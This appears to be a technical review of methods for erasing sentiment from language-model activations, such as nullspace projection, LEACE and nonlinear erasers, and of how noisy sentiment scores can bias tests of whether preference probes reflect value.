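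The networks' performance on the tasks was a poor guide to what the deletion had removed. The deletion reduced a bracket network's accuracy by close to a third, although the new probe had lost no accuracy. On parity and permutations, the reduction was less than 5 percent. Jiang concludes that as long as the property is still readable after the deletion, the size of the drop does not show whether a network relies on the property. Likewise, Pythia's fall to 62 percent is good evidence that the model's answers depended on the sentiment direction, but it does not show that the remaining activations were free of sentiment.

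A refit test checks for remaining sentiment by training one new sentiment probe on the residualized activations. This test should come before interpreting any other results. If the new probe still detects sentiment, a preference probe trained on the same activations may be using that sentiment information.

### Iterative nullspace projection

When the refit test fails, researchers can repeat the deletion until it passes. This is iterative nullspace projection:

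1. Train a linear probe for the property on the activations.
2. Project the probe's weight vector out of every activation.
3. Train a new probe from scratch on the edited activations, and test it on examples it has not seen.
4. If the new probe beats chance, project out its weight vector too, and go back to step 3.
5. Stop when a new probe does no better than chance, or when the number of deleted directions reaches a limit set in advance.

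The k deleted directions span a subspace. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span it, the edited activation is

h − QQᵀh.

Researchers can then make this edit while the model runs and see whether it can still do the task.

Deleting many directions does damage whatever they encode. Jiang therefore also deleted a random subspace with the same number of dimensions and compared the two losses, each expressed as

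relative drop = (normal accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (normal accuracy − chance).

A relative drop of 1 means that the network performs at chance. On parity and permutations, deleting the probe subspace gave drops between 0.78 and 0.98 for nine of the ten combinations of task and design, compared with at most 0.04 for random subspaces. Deleting only one direction had made it look as if these networks barely used the property.

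Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained language models on parity, Pythia-160M, which uses attention, and Mamba-130M, which instead carries a running state from token to token. Deleting up to 256 of the 768 dimensions at one layer gave relative drops of 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba. Deleting random subspaces of the same size gave drops of 0.024 and 0.013. The results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia, but the gap is wide enough to show that the models relied on what the probes had found.

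The procedure often reached its deletion limit before the probe fell to chance, which happened in only 4 of 16 runs across both pretrained models and two tasks. In the other runs, the property was still partly readable after Jiang had deleted a third of the dimensions, so the measured drops probably understate the effect of complete removal. The bracket networks reached a limit of 100 directions out of 128 in every run. Deleting random subspaces of that size caused drops of 0.31 to 0.64, which made the comparison nearly useless. The comparison was clearer at 32 directions, where the drop was 0.83 for the transformer and 0.04 for random directions. A study that uses this method on sentiment should therefore report both the number of deleted directions and the accuracy of the last probe.

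Even when a new probe falls to chance, the network may still encode the feature. In one of Jiang's parity runs, 23 deletions lowered a new probe's score to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, but the network solved the task as well as before. It may have used a nonlinear encoding, which no linear probe could detect.

### Matching the size of the deletion

A random subspace with the right number of dimensions can still be too weak a control, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. In the two Qwen2.5 models studied in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, a single direction accounted for more than 99 percent of the activation variance on neutral text. Projecting out a random direction in a space of d dimensions removes on average only 1/d of an activation's squared length. Projecting out a direction derived from data may remove much more and disrupt the model for that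 reason alone.

For each of eight emotions, the study's researchers took the mean activation of texts with that emotion and subtracted the average of the other seven means. The eight resulting vectors sum to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions. Each text then gets eight scores, one along each vector. A logistic probe using only these scores classified tweets as positive or negative with 88.66 percent accuracy in the model with half a billion parameters and 90.70 percent in the one with 3 billion. Probes on the full activations did only slightly better, at 91.70 and 93.46 percent.

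The researchers then deleted the seven dimensions from one layer while the models themselves classified tweets. Accuracy fell by 9.33 and 9.67 points, compared with 0.78 and 0.46 for random seven-dimensional subspaces. But the emotion subspace accounted for 4.66 and 8.10 percent of the activations' energy, and the random subspaces for only 0.77 and 0.35 percent. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed only a fraction β of the emotion component,

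h′ = h − βQQᵀh,

and chose β for each text so that the change had the same energy as the random deletion. The emotion deletion now cost only 2.39 and 1.10 points more than the random one. On film reviews the difference was 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither figure was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even the tweet result for the larger model is fragile, because one method of correction finds it significant and another does not.

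The partial deletion tests whether the models are more sensitive to a change within the emotion subspace than to an equally large change elsewhere. The energy of the change grows with β², so the reported percentages imply a typical β of about 0.4 in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger. When β is 0.2, each component in the subspace keeps 80 percent of its size, and a new probe can undo the edit by multiplying its weights by 1.25. Because the deletion removes no information, the small differences don't show that the models barely need the subspace.

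The full deletion is better evidence of whether sentiment survives. Both models still classified 77.83 percent of the tweets correctly, keeping about three quarters of their original margin over chance, even though the scores along these seven dimensions had been almost as informative as the full activations. Sentiment must have reached the models' answers some other way, perhaps through other directions in the same layer or through tokens after the tweet, which the researchers left unedited and which could already have held a summary of the tweet's sentiment.

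Later layers can also restore a deleted component. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment on a different behaviour in which the researchers found a direction at layer 40 but, for this reason, deleted it at all 80 layers. The behaviour became rarer but did not disappear. As a control, they deleted a random direction. This changed the wording of 42 of 50 responses in one half of the experiment and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour persisted. Such changes are useful to report because a random deletion that altered nothing would be a poor control.

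### Sentiment that varies with style

A sentiment direction is an average over many texts, so the difference between positive and negative may point in a different direction in particular kinds of text. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* measured this in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. For the study, GPT-4o wrote positive and negative accounts of 221 everyday events, in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences.

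When averaged over events, the activation differences between positive and negative accounts pointed in almost the same direction regardless of tone or audience. Their cosines with a direction built from other events were 0.95 to 0.98. But in individual pairs, this shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30 percent of the difference's squared length, so removing it left 83 to 91 percent of the length.

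Most of that remainder may come from the wording of individual sentences. But part of it was systematic, because the researchers could predict a pair's tone or audience from the remainder more accurately than with shuffled labels. Some sentiment was therefore still linearly readable. If the average remainder differs between tones, it cannot be zero for all of them. In at least one tone, positive and negative texts still have different mean activations, so by the theorem in *LEACE* a linear probe trained on that tone can beat a constant guess. A probe trained on all the tones together could miss this sentiment, because the remainders may cancel out across tones.

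The tasks used for the preference vector also vary in style, from casual requests to competition problems, so researchers should run the refit test within each collection as well as on the whole pool.

Emotional content also has more than one dimension. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that emotion vectors in three models vary mainly along two axes, valence and arousal (calm to excited). Moving the activations along these axes changed how often the models refused requests and how sycophantic they were. Deleting valence alone would leave arousal in place. If a model tends to choose exciting tasks, arousal could also confound a preference probe.

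### Removing the preference vector

Gilg and colleagues projected the preference vector out of every token's activation at one or more of Gemma's layers, then had the model choose between pairs of tasks again. The model's most frequent choice across three samples stayed the same in 98 to 99 percent of pairs, even at layer 23, where adding the vector had its largest effect on choice.

This result suggests that sentiment could still affect a model's choices even if deleting a sentiment direction leaves them unchanged. The same test would also rule out the preference vector, although adding it to one task and subtracting it from the other moved the probability of choosing a task from about 1 percent to about 99 percent.

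Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, found a similar mismatch in models that navigate a maze. They identified a direction that separates good outcomes from bad ones. Adding it changed the base model's actions, but removing it left the natural effect of the cues almost intact. After reinforcement learning on the maze, the model depended more on the direction. The results of a deletion experiment on one version of a model may therefore not hold for a later version.

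Deleting random directions changed Gemma's choices more than deleting the preference vector did. Deleting one of five random directions lowered agreement with the original choices to between 75 and 96 percent. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on many directions, some of which a random deletion happens to disrupt. They also acknowledge that deleting one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter, though the effect of the random deletions counts against this.

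Unequal energy may also distort the comparison. The random vectors had the same length as the preference vector, but deleting them may not change the activations by the same amount. Jiang found a probe direction in Mamba that carried no more energy than a random direction. Deleting it reduced the model's accuracy on parity by 0.02 percent, although deleting a larger subspace removed most of that accuracy. Jiang treats a single-direction result as uninterpretable unless the direction carries at least three times the energy of a random one. The same check would help explain the Gemma result.

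### Why refit tests need held-out topics

Gilg and colleagues also applied repeated projection to the preference vector at layer 32. They deleted it, trained a new probe for utilities, deleted that probe's direction, and so on. On new tasks from the familiar topics, prediction barely got worse. This looks like strong evidence that Gemma stores its preferences redundantly.

The results were very different when the researchers trained each new probe with one of 13 topics left out and tested it on that topic. After a single deletion, prediction on the left-out topics collapsed. The new probes had apparently learned which features go with high utility within the topics they had seen. A probe that detects mathematics and hacking, for instance, can predict that Gemma will prefer a new mathematics problem to a new hacking request, but it is little help in predicting preferences about cookery. Gilg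 and colleagues conclude that the later directions encode topic-specific confounds.

The second direction may carry more than a fixed record of topics. The first three directions were also tested as predictors of preferences under 20 persona prompts, which change what the model prefers. The second did almost as well as the original preference vector, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58, whereas a fixed record of topics would probably be poor at predicting preferences that shift with the persona. The third direction worked for personas with positive values, at about 0.50, but fell to about 0.16 for those that reverse the model's usual preferences.

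The same ambiguity affects refit tests for sentiment. In the earlier example with tone and harmlessness, a new tone probe still works after researchers delete the tone number, but only because harmless requests usually sound pleasant. Someone relying on the refit test would wrongly conclude that tone had survived. Radwan and colleagues refitted their probe on film reviews alone, so some of its AUC of 0.907 could come from features that accompany praise or criticism in such reviews.

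Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by training the new sentiment probe on some topics and testing it on others. A second copy of general sentiment should still work on a new topic, while a topic proxy should fail. The original probe has to pass the same test first, or a failure after deletion means nothing. Even then, some cases remain unclear. Harmlessness could predict tone in every topic and so pass as a copy of sentiment. Testing on topics where tone and harmlessness are unrelated would help with this. Real sentiment could also fail the test if it lies along different directions in different topics, as it partly does for different tones. Fitting a separate probe within each topic would help here.

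## Affect encoded nonlinearly

A refit test detects leftover sentiment only if a linear probe can decode it. The test can miss sentiment in two cases. A layer may encode features that a later layer can combine into sentiment, without encoding sentiment itself. Or a model's preferences may depend on sentiment nonlinearly, in a way that linear regression misses. This nonlinear dependence can mislead researchers who use a linear preference probe. Researchers who ablate sentiment in a running model have to deal with both problems.

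### Sentiment that a later layer computes

Let a be the polarity of a word, 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". Let b be −1 if the sentence negates the word and 1 if it does not. The sentiment of the phrase is then the product ab:

| Phrase | a | b | ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bad | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| not good | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| not bad | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers, a and b, and the four phrases are equally common. The positive phrases have activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the negative phrases have (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the activations already linearly guard sentiment. LEACE leaves them unchanged, and a new linear probe for sentiment learns only a constant.

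The next layer can nevertheless recover sentiment completely. It needs only two neurons of a common kind, called ReLU, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise:

ab = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1.

For "good" and "not bad", one neuron outputs 2 and the total is 1. For "bad" and "not good", both neurons output 0 and the total is −1. The model's choices could therefore still depend entirely on sentiment even after researchers applied a linear eraser and passed a refit test.

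Erasure at a single layer also fails if that layer has already computed the product. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that models often have a direction for the exclusive-or of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. For features with the values 1 and −1, this is the product with its sign reversed. The activation at such a layer would be (a, b, ab). LEACE would delete ab but keep a and b, and the next layer could multiply them again. Concept scrubbing largely prevents this because it fits a new edit after every layer, including the one that rebuilds the product.

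The example depends on how common negation is. If only 10 percent of the phrases contain a negation, word polarity has a covariance of 0.8 with sentiment. LEACE then deletes a, leaving only b for the next layer. The failure is therefore most severe in balanced sets of contrasting sentences, which researchers often build to make an experiment cleaner.

Real negation also doesn't work exactly like a product. *Linguistically Regularized LSTMs for Sentiment Classification* (2016) notes that "not good" is negative but "not bad" is closer to neutral. If "not bad" gets a sentiment score of 0 and the phrases are equally common, both a and b have some covariance with sentiment. LEACE deletes their sum and keeps their difference, a − b, from which no linear probe can predict the score. But the difference is 0 for "good" and "not bad", and 2 or −2 for "bad" and "not good". Its absolute value, which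 the next layer can compute, still explains 82 percent of the variance in sentiment, compared with the 18 percent that a linear probe could explain before the edit.

Experiments on small models suggest that they process word polarity before sentence sentiment. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, swapped activations between contrasting sentences one layer at a time and measured the effect on a sentiment probe at the final layer. In the first four of the model's twelve layers, the effect of a sentiment word hardly depended on its context. Its variability across contexts averaged 0.038 in those layers and 0.356 in the later ones. Adding or removing a simple negation, as in "nice" and "not nice", had the largest effect in the last layer, although double negation had its largest effect in the second. Because the probe read the final layer, the method may exaggerate the importance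 of late layers. Tigges and colleagues saw a similar sequence in GPT-2 small, where a word's value along the sentiment direction flipped during processing if the context negated the word. An eraser fitted to sentence sentiment in an early layer might therefore miss much of the information that later layers use to compute that sentiment.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The word "not" doesn't indicate the answer by itself, so the model has to combine it with "amphibian". In both models, attention carries "not" to the position of the negated word, and the middle layers build a representation of the whole negated phrase. The representation of "not gas", for example, promotes words such as "solid". The paper found evidence of this promotion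 in more than 80 percent of its examples. The models also suppressed the negated concept, but less strongly.

These prompts concern categories rather than sentiment, but they show the kind of composition the example needs. They also show that a model may compute a negation without using it in its answer. Llama preferred the right answer on only 50.5 percent of negated prompts, but on 67.8 percent when the researchers disabled the later layers' attention to earlier words. If sentiment works the same way, a choice could depend on both the polarity of single words and the meaning of the sentence, and researchers would have to remove both.

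### Zero covariance without independence

Now let sentiment S take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and suppose that the model prefers neutral tasks. A neutral task has a utility of 1, and every other task has a utility of 0. Utility is then entirely a function of sentiment:

u = 1 − S².

Positive and negative tasks have the same utility, so the line that best predicts utility from sentiment is flat. The product Su is zero for every task, and S averages zero, which gives

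Cov(S, u) = E[Su] − E[S] E[u] = 0.

Residualization only subtracts the mean from the utilities. Researchers who checked only the correlation would conclude that the model's preferences are unrelated to tone.

The result holds even without perfect symmetry. If 20 percent of the tasks are negative, 30 percent neutral and 50 percent positive, sentiment and utility correlate at about −0.25, so residualization removes only about 6 percent of the variance in utility. Gemma's preference for mathematics could produce a weaker version of this pattern, because competition problems are nearly neutral in tone.

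A linear preference probe can detect such a preference only if the activations hold emotional intensity as a separate quantity. Suppose the activations consist of S and S². The probe can then predict utility exactly from S². LEACE, fitted to the sentiment score S, removes S but keeps S², which has zero covariance with S. A new sentiment probe then fails to predict S, as it should, but a new preference probe works as well as before, so the preference would seem to be independent of sentiment.

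In the negation example, by contrast, a linear preference probe at the edited layer isn't confounded by sentiment, because it can't multiply a by b and so can't use the sentiment that a later layer will compute. An ablation experiment can still be confounded, because the rest of the model is nonlinear. It can also use S², so the neutral-preference problem affects ablation too.

A linear edit is enough for a linear preference probe. Researchers can fit LEACE with negative, neutral and positive as three classes, which makes the mean activation equal in all three and removes S² along with S. A finer scale with ten sentiment bins would use at most nine of Gemma's 5,376 dimensions. When the mean activation is the same in every bin, the activations have zero covariance with any function of the bin. If utility depended only on the bin, no linear probe could then predict it better than a constant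 guess. The equivalent correction to the utilities subtracts each bin's mean utility instead of a fitted line.

### The geometry of emotion in real models

Studies of emotion in language models suggest that a separate coordinate for intensity is realistic. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in Reddit comments that people had labelled. For each pair of emotions, they trained a linear classifier on the activations and used its accuracy as the distance between them. They then drew a flat map of the emotions from these distances.

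On this map the emotions form a V, with neutral near the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative ones along the other. Human ratings of valence and arousal have a similar shape, because people tend to rate both very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions as more arousing. The map matched human ratings better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32, and 34 of Llama-3-70B-Instruct's 80.

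To test for curvature, Choi and Weber compared the flat map with one from Isomap, a method that can unroll a bent line because it measures distance along chains of neighbouring points. With only one dimension, Isomap preserved the neighbourhoods of the emotions much better than the flat method did. On a measure called trustworthiness, the median gain was 0.161 for Gemma and 0.127 for Mistral. With two or more dimensions, the two methods usually differed by less than 0.03.

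One would expect this from a V, which spans two dimensions. Its coordinates are roughly valence and the absolute value of valence, or intensity. For the values −1, 0 and 1, the absolute value equals the square, so the geometry resembles the neutral-preference example. Deleting only the valence axis would leave intensity, which a linear probe can read. Deleting both axes should remove most of the V.

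Other comparisons also suggest that the curvature is mild. For the middle 80 percent of pairs, distances along the chains were 1.00 to 1.80 times the straight-line distances in Gemma and 0.80 to 1.42 times in Mistral. A path along a surface can't be shorter than the straight line between its endpoints, so the ratios below 1 show that classifier accuracy is only a rough stand-in for distance. Choi and Weber call the nonlinearity modest and consider linear analysis adequate for most purposes.

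They also found that the distances between emotions spread over many dimensions, about 17 in Gemma and between 9 and 14 in Mistral. That many dimensions would make it hard to erase affect by removing two directions, but the estimate for Gemma, which covers only 20 emotions, may reflect the measure of distance more than the model. The classifiers for Gemma averaged over 90 percent accuracy in every layer, so most emotions must be almost equally far apart, and points that are all equally far apart need nearly as many dimensions as there are points.

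Sun and colleagues found a circular geometry, whereas Choi and Weber had found a V-shaped one. Sun and colleagues computed a vector for each of 27 emotions by subtracting the mean activation of neutral texts from the mean activation of texts with that emotion. They asked the model to rate the name of each emotion for valence and arousal, then looked for axes that reproduced those ratings. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first principal component of the emotion vectors correlated with valence at 0.89, and a combination of several components reached 0.97. For arousal, the best single component reached only 0.54, and a combination reached 0.87.

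A single direction therefore captures about 79 percent of the variance in valence across the emotions, but less than a third of the variance in arousal. The higher figures for combinations come from a regression fitted to only 27 emotions, so they are probably optimistic. When Sun and colleagues applied the finished axes to 44,728 English words with human ratings, the correlation was at most 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. Part of the drop may instead be because arousal is hard to judge from a word without context.

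The circle is only approximate. In Llama, the standard deviation of the emotions' distances from its centre was about a quarter of the average distance, and in the two Qwen3 models it was about a third. On a perfect circle, the arousal left after deleting valence determines how strong the valence was, but not whether it was positive or negative. A linear probe could recover this strength if the emotions formed a V, but recovering it from a circle would take a nonlinear step. When Sun and colleagues pushed Llama's activations in either direction along the valence axis, the generated text became more arousing, so the two dimensions aren't fully separate in the model's output either.

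Both studies support linear methods that remove several directions rather than one. They can't show how common the negation problem is, because Sun and colleagues compare mean activations, and Choi and Weber derive their distances from linear classifiers. In the balanced negation example, the means are equal and a linear classifier learns nothing, so both methods would miss the sentiment that a later layer can compute.

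### How nonlinear erasers work

To guard against every possible probe, an eraser has to make the edited activations statistically independent of sentiment. The whole distribution of activations, and not only its mean, must then be the same for positive and negative texts. The usual tool is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two activations are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

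k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls.

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) uses kernels to map activations into a much larger space of nonlinear features, then erases a concept linearly there. It tested this method on gender in word and text representations and concluded that nonlinear erasure was still an open problem. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that such an edit protects only against probes that are linear in the chosen features, so a probe that combines those features nonlinearly may still recover the concept. *LEACE* conjectures that defeating every nonlinear probe without damaging the data requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

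Newer methods compare whole distributions. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, introduced a method called LEOPARD, which searches for an orthogonal projection that makes the classes indistinguishable. It minimises the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = (mean similarity within class 1) + (mean similarity within class 2) − 2 × (mean similarity between the classes).

With a Gaussian kernel, this is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The researchers choose how many dimensions to keep, and the algorithm adjusts the projection by gradient descent. A cascaded version first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE, because density matching alone can leave some linear information behind.

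In the negation example, LEOPARD could keep a or b but not both. Each number alone has the same distribution in positive and negative phrases, but any other direction mixes the two and carries information about their product. Making the activation independent of sentiment therefore removes half of it, even though neither half alone carries information about sentiment.

LEOPARD assumes that a linear subspace holds all the information about the concept and that the concept has discrete classes. A continuous sentiment score would have to be divided into bins before LEOPARD could use it. For continuous concepts, Saillenfest and Lemberger recommend two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM.

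Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress data and reconstruct it. The encoder turns an activation X into a code Z. The decoder receives both Z and the concept's label C, and tries to reproduce X. Since the decoder gets the label for free, the code has no need to contain it. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(Z, C),

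where λ sets the weight of the second term. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly smooth functions of the code covary with functions of the label. With suitable kernels it is zero only if the two are independent. It would detect both worked examples, because it takes account of functions such as ab and S².

The method comes with a theorem about the ideal case. Let H be entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and let I(X; Z) be the information that X and Z share. If the code is independent of the label, then

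I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C).

When reconstruction is perfect, Z and C together determine X, so the last term is zero. The code then keeps as much information about the activation as any code independent of the label can.

The theorem about what the code keeps assumes that each activation is a function of the concept and a remainder U, that no two combinations give the same activation, and that U is independent of the concept. It also assumes that the concept takes discrete values. Real training reaches neither perfect reconstruction nor exact independence, so the theorem describes a target. The independence of U is a strong assumption for sentiment, which usually varies with topic and harmfulness. In the paper's simulation, the more closely a coordinate of U depended on the concept, the more of that coordinate the code lost.

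### Tests on gender, profession and toxicity

The standard test uses 399,423 short biographies, each with a gender label and one of 28 professions. Researchers erase gender from a language model's representation of each biography, then train small neural networks to predict gender and profession from what remains. Saillenfest and Lemberger report these accuracies for BERT, an older language model whose representations have 768 numbers:

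| Representation | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| After LEACE | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| After cascaded LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| After cascaded LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

After LEACE, a nonlinear probe could still predict gender almost perfectly, which is consistent with LEACE's guarantee because it covers only linear probes. LEOPARD removed nearly all of the gender information by deleting more than 600 dimensions, which also made profession much harder to predict.

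Simai and colleagues' autoencoder lost less information about profession. On the same biographies and model, it reduced gender accuracy to about 56 percent and kept profession accuracy at about 74 percent. At a similar level of erasure, Akbari and colleagues' method kept profession accuracy at 56 percent, or 61 percent when it could also use the profession labels. On representations from Llama-3.2-1B, the autoencoder kept profession accuracy at about 81 percent but left gender accuracy at about 63 percent. Simai and colleagues tested erasure with larger probes than Saillenfest and Lemberger did, which makes their BERT result more impressive, but they report only the best of five training runs.

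Neither study tested erasing sentiment. Both used tweets labeled for sentiment, but they tried to erase race, which the dataset's makers inferred from dialect, and preserve sentiment. With LEOPARD's strongest setting for these tweets, accuracy fell from 88.0 to 56.8 percent for race and from 75.8 to 67.4 percent for sentiment. Good results on gender may not carry over to sentiment, which comes in degrees and depends on how words combine.

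The closest test is on toxicity. Simai and colleagues replaced each final-layer activation from Qwen2.5-7B with the decoder's output for a chosen toxicity label. New probes then identified the original label with 77.1 percent accuracy, down from 86.8 percent before the replacement; chance is 50 percent. The prompt's topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4 percent accuracy, so a method that preserves topic can't reduce probe accuracy much further. A sentiment eraser would probably face a similar limit.

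The experiment also shows that a nonlinear eraser is hard to use in a running model. The next layer can't use the code Z directly, so researchers have to decode it into an ordinary activation, and reconstruction errors build up as the model generates text. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding without changing the label did similar damage. A larger code trained on more token positions brought perplexity down to 10.9. For their main results, Simai and colleagues kept the original activation and added only the difference between the decoder's outputs for the two labels. This edit steers the model but does not guarantee that the concept is gone.

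Even a perfect eraser could miss sentiment if researchers applied it to one token at a time. In "not good", the activation at "good" may hold only the word's polarity, and the activation at "not" only the negation. If the four combinations of polarity and negation are equally common, each activation is fully independent of the phrase's sentiment, so the eraser removes nothing. But the two activations together determine the sentiment, and attention can combine them, as it does for the negated categories that Zhou and colleagues studied. An ablation meant to remove sentiment from a running model would therefore have to make the activations at all tokens jointly independent of it. LEOPARD and the autoencoder were tested on erasing a concept from a single vector per text.

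## Errors in the measurement of sentiment

Every method described so far starts from a sentiment score or label for each text, and even perfect erasure removes only what that score measures. If the score measures sentiment imprecisely, some sentiment stays in the data after researchers control for it, a problem epidemiologists call residual confounding. A preference probe can then predict utilities from the remaining sentiment, and its success looks like evidence of value.

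### Controlling for a noisy score

Let p be a probe's score for a task, u the task's utility and s its measured sentiment. The partial correlation between p and u is the correlation that remains after researchers regress both on s and keep the residuals. It depends only on the three ordinary correlations:

r(p, u | s) = (r_pu − r_ps · r_us) / √((1 − r_ps²)(1 − r_us²)).

Suppose that a probe detects nothing of value. True sentiment T correlates at 0.9 with the probe's score and at 0.8 with utility, and the two share nothing else, so they correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Controlling for T would bring this to zero. But researchers have only s, which correlates with T at 0.8. If the errors in s are random, s correlates at 0.72 with the probe's score and at 0.64 with utility, which gives

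(0.72 − 0.72 × 0.64) / √((1 − 0.72²)(1 − 0.64²)) ≈ 0.49.

About two thirds of the original correlation remains after residualization, and all of that remainder is due to sentiment. It shrinks only slowly as the measurement of sentiment improves. The table also gives the reliability of s, which is the share of its variance that comes from true sentiment and equals the square of its correlation with T.

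| Correlation of measured with true sentiment | Reliability | Partial correlation left over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Adding more tasks makes the false result look more certain. With 50 tasks, a partial correlation of 0.21 has a t-statistic of about 1.5, below the usual threshold of about 2. With 1,000 tasks, the number Gilg and colleagues used to test their probe, the t-statistic is 6.7. With 4,000 tasks, even the leftover correlation of 0.05 is significant. A larger sample reduces random variation in the estimate but does not remove the bias caused by errors in measuring sentiment.

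Residualizing only the utilities has the same problem. In the worked case, the probe's score still correlates at 0.34 with the adjusted utilities. True sentiment accounts for 14 percent of the variance in these utilities, and the scorer's errors, with their sign reversed, account for another 25 percent. If a scorer marks a request for a "killer chocolate cake" as negative, residualization raises that task's adjusted utility. A probe that detects the word "killer" can then predict the increase, although the word had no effect on the model's choices.

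Random errors in the utilities or in the probe's score are less dangerous than errors in the sentiment measure s. They shrink the correlation between utilities and score, and the correlation of each with s, in proportion, so they can hide a real partial correlation but can't create a false one.

### How often noisy controls mislead

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated what happens when researchers control for a confounder measured with error. Swimming pool deaths rise on days when shops sell more ice cream, because hot weather increases both. In a simulated summer of 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. With these ratings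 as the control, the correlation remained significant in 92 percent of 10,000 repetitions.

They also calculated how often a researcher would wrongly find a separate effect under conditions typical of different fields. The rate should be 5 percent.

| Observations | Correlation of the confounder with predictor and outcome | False positives at reliability 0.4 | False positives at reliability 0.8 |
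|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The error rate was usually highest at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. In the table's calculations, the predictor and the confounder have the same reliability, so when reliability is very low, both measures correlate only weakly with other variables and there is little correlation to misinterpret.

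Preference and sentiment may be the same property even if a preference score and a sentiment score each predict a model's choices in a regression that includes both. Two noisy measures of a single property can produce this pattern, because each contains information that the other misses. Westfall and Yarkoni found that both measures were significant more than 65 percent of the time with reliabilities of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and 300 observations. The rate approaches 100 percent as the sample grows.

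### Correcting for reliability

One remedy for measurement error is a structural equation model, which treats true sentiment as a hidden variable and each measured score as that variable plus error. If researchers have several independent scores for each text, the model estimates the size of the error from how much the scores disagree. If they have only one score per text, they must assume a reliability α and fix the error variance at 1 − α times the variance of the score.

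When only the sentiment score needs correcting, the calculation is simple. Random error shrinks every correlation with s by a factor of √α, so researchers divide r_ps and r_us by √α before computing the partial correlation:

(α · r_pu − r_ps · r_us) / √((α − r_ps²)(α − r_us²)).

With the correct reliability of α = 0.64, the numerator in the worked case is zero, so the false result disappears. But the answer is sensitive to α. Assuming 0.80 leaves a partial correlation of 0.35, and assuming 0.60 gives −0.23. Below about 0.52, the formula has no valid answer because it implies a correlation above 1 between true sentiment and the probe's score.

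Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities. They did this with two agreeableness questionnaires to test whether each predicted illegal drug use after controlling for the other. Both did only if their reliabilities were assumed to be at least 0.92, but the reliabilities estimated from the individual questions were 0.73 and 0.79.

Researchers can also calculate the reliability of the sentiment score at which sentiment would explain the whole correlation between p and u, which is r_ps · r_us / r_pu. Suppose a probe's score correlated with utility at 0.87, and measured sentiment correlated with each of them at 0.5. Sentiment could explain the whole correlation only if the reliability of its score were about 0.29. If independent raters agreed far better than that, random error would be an unlikely explanation.

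The correction assumes that the scorer's errors are unrelated to the probe's score and to utility. This assumption may fail if a language model rates the texts, because that model may make the same errors on ironic texts as the model under study. The sentiment score would then correlate with the probe's score for reasons other than sentiment, and the correction would remove too much.

If two people rate the same texts independently and equally well, the correlation between their ratings estimates the reliability of one rater. A deterministic classifier gives identical scores when run twice, so its apparent reliability is 1 even if the scores are wrong. Averaging independent ratings raises reliability. Six raters with a reliability of 0.64 each have a combined reliability of 0.91, which lowers the false partial correlation in the worked case from 0.49 to 0.19.

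The correction reduces statistical power, because uncertainty about sentiment carries over into the estimate. In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations with strong confounding, detecting a true partial correlation of 0.2 with 80 percent power required about 200 observations when the control was measured perfectly, 400 when its reliability was 0.8, and 2,300 when its reliability was 0.4. A pool of 6,000 tasks is large enough for all three cases.

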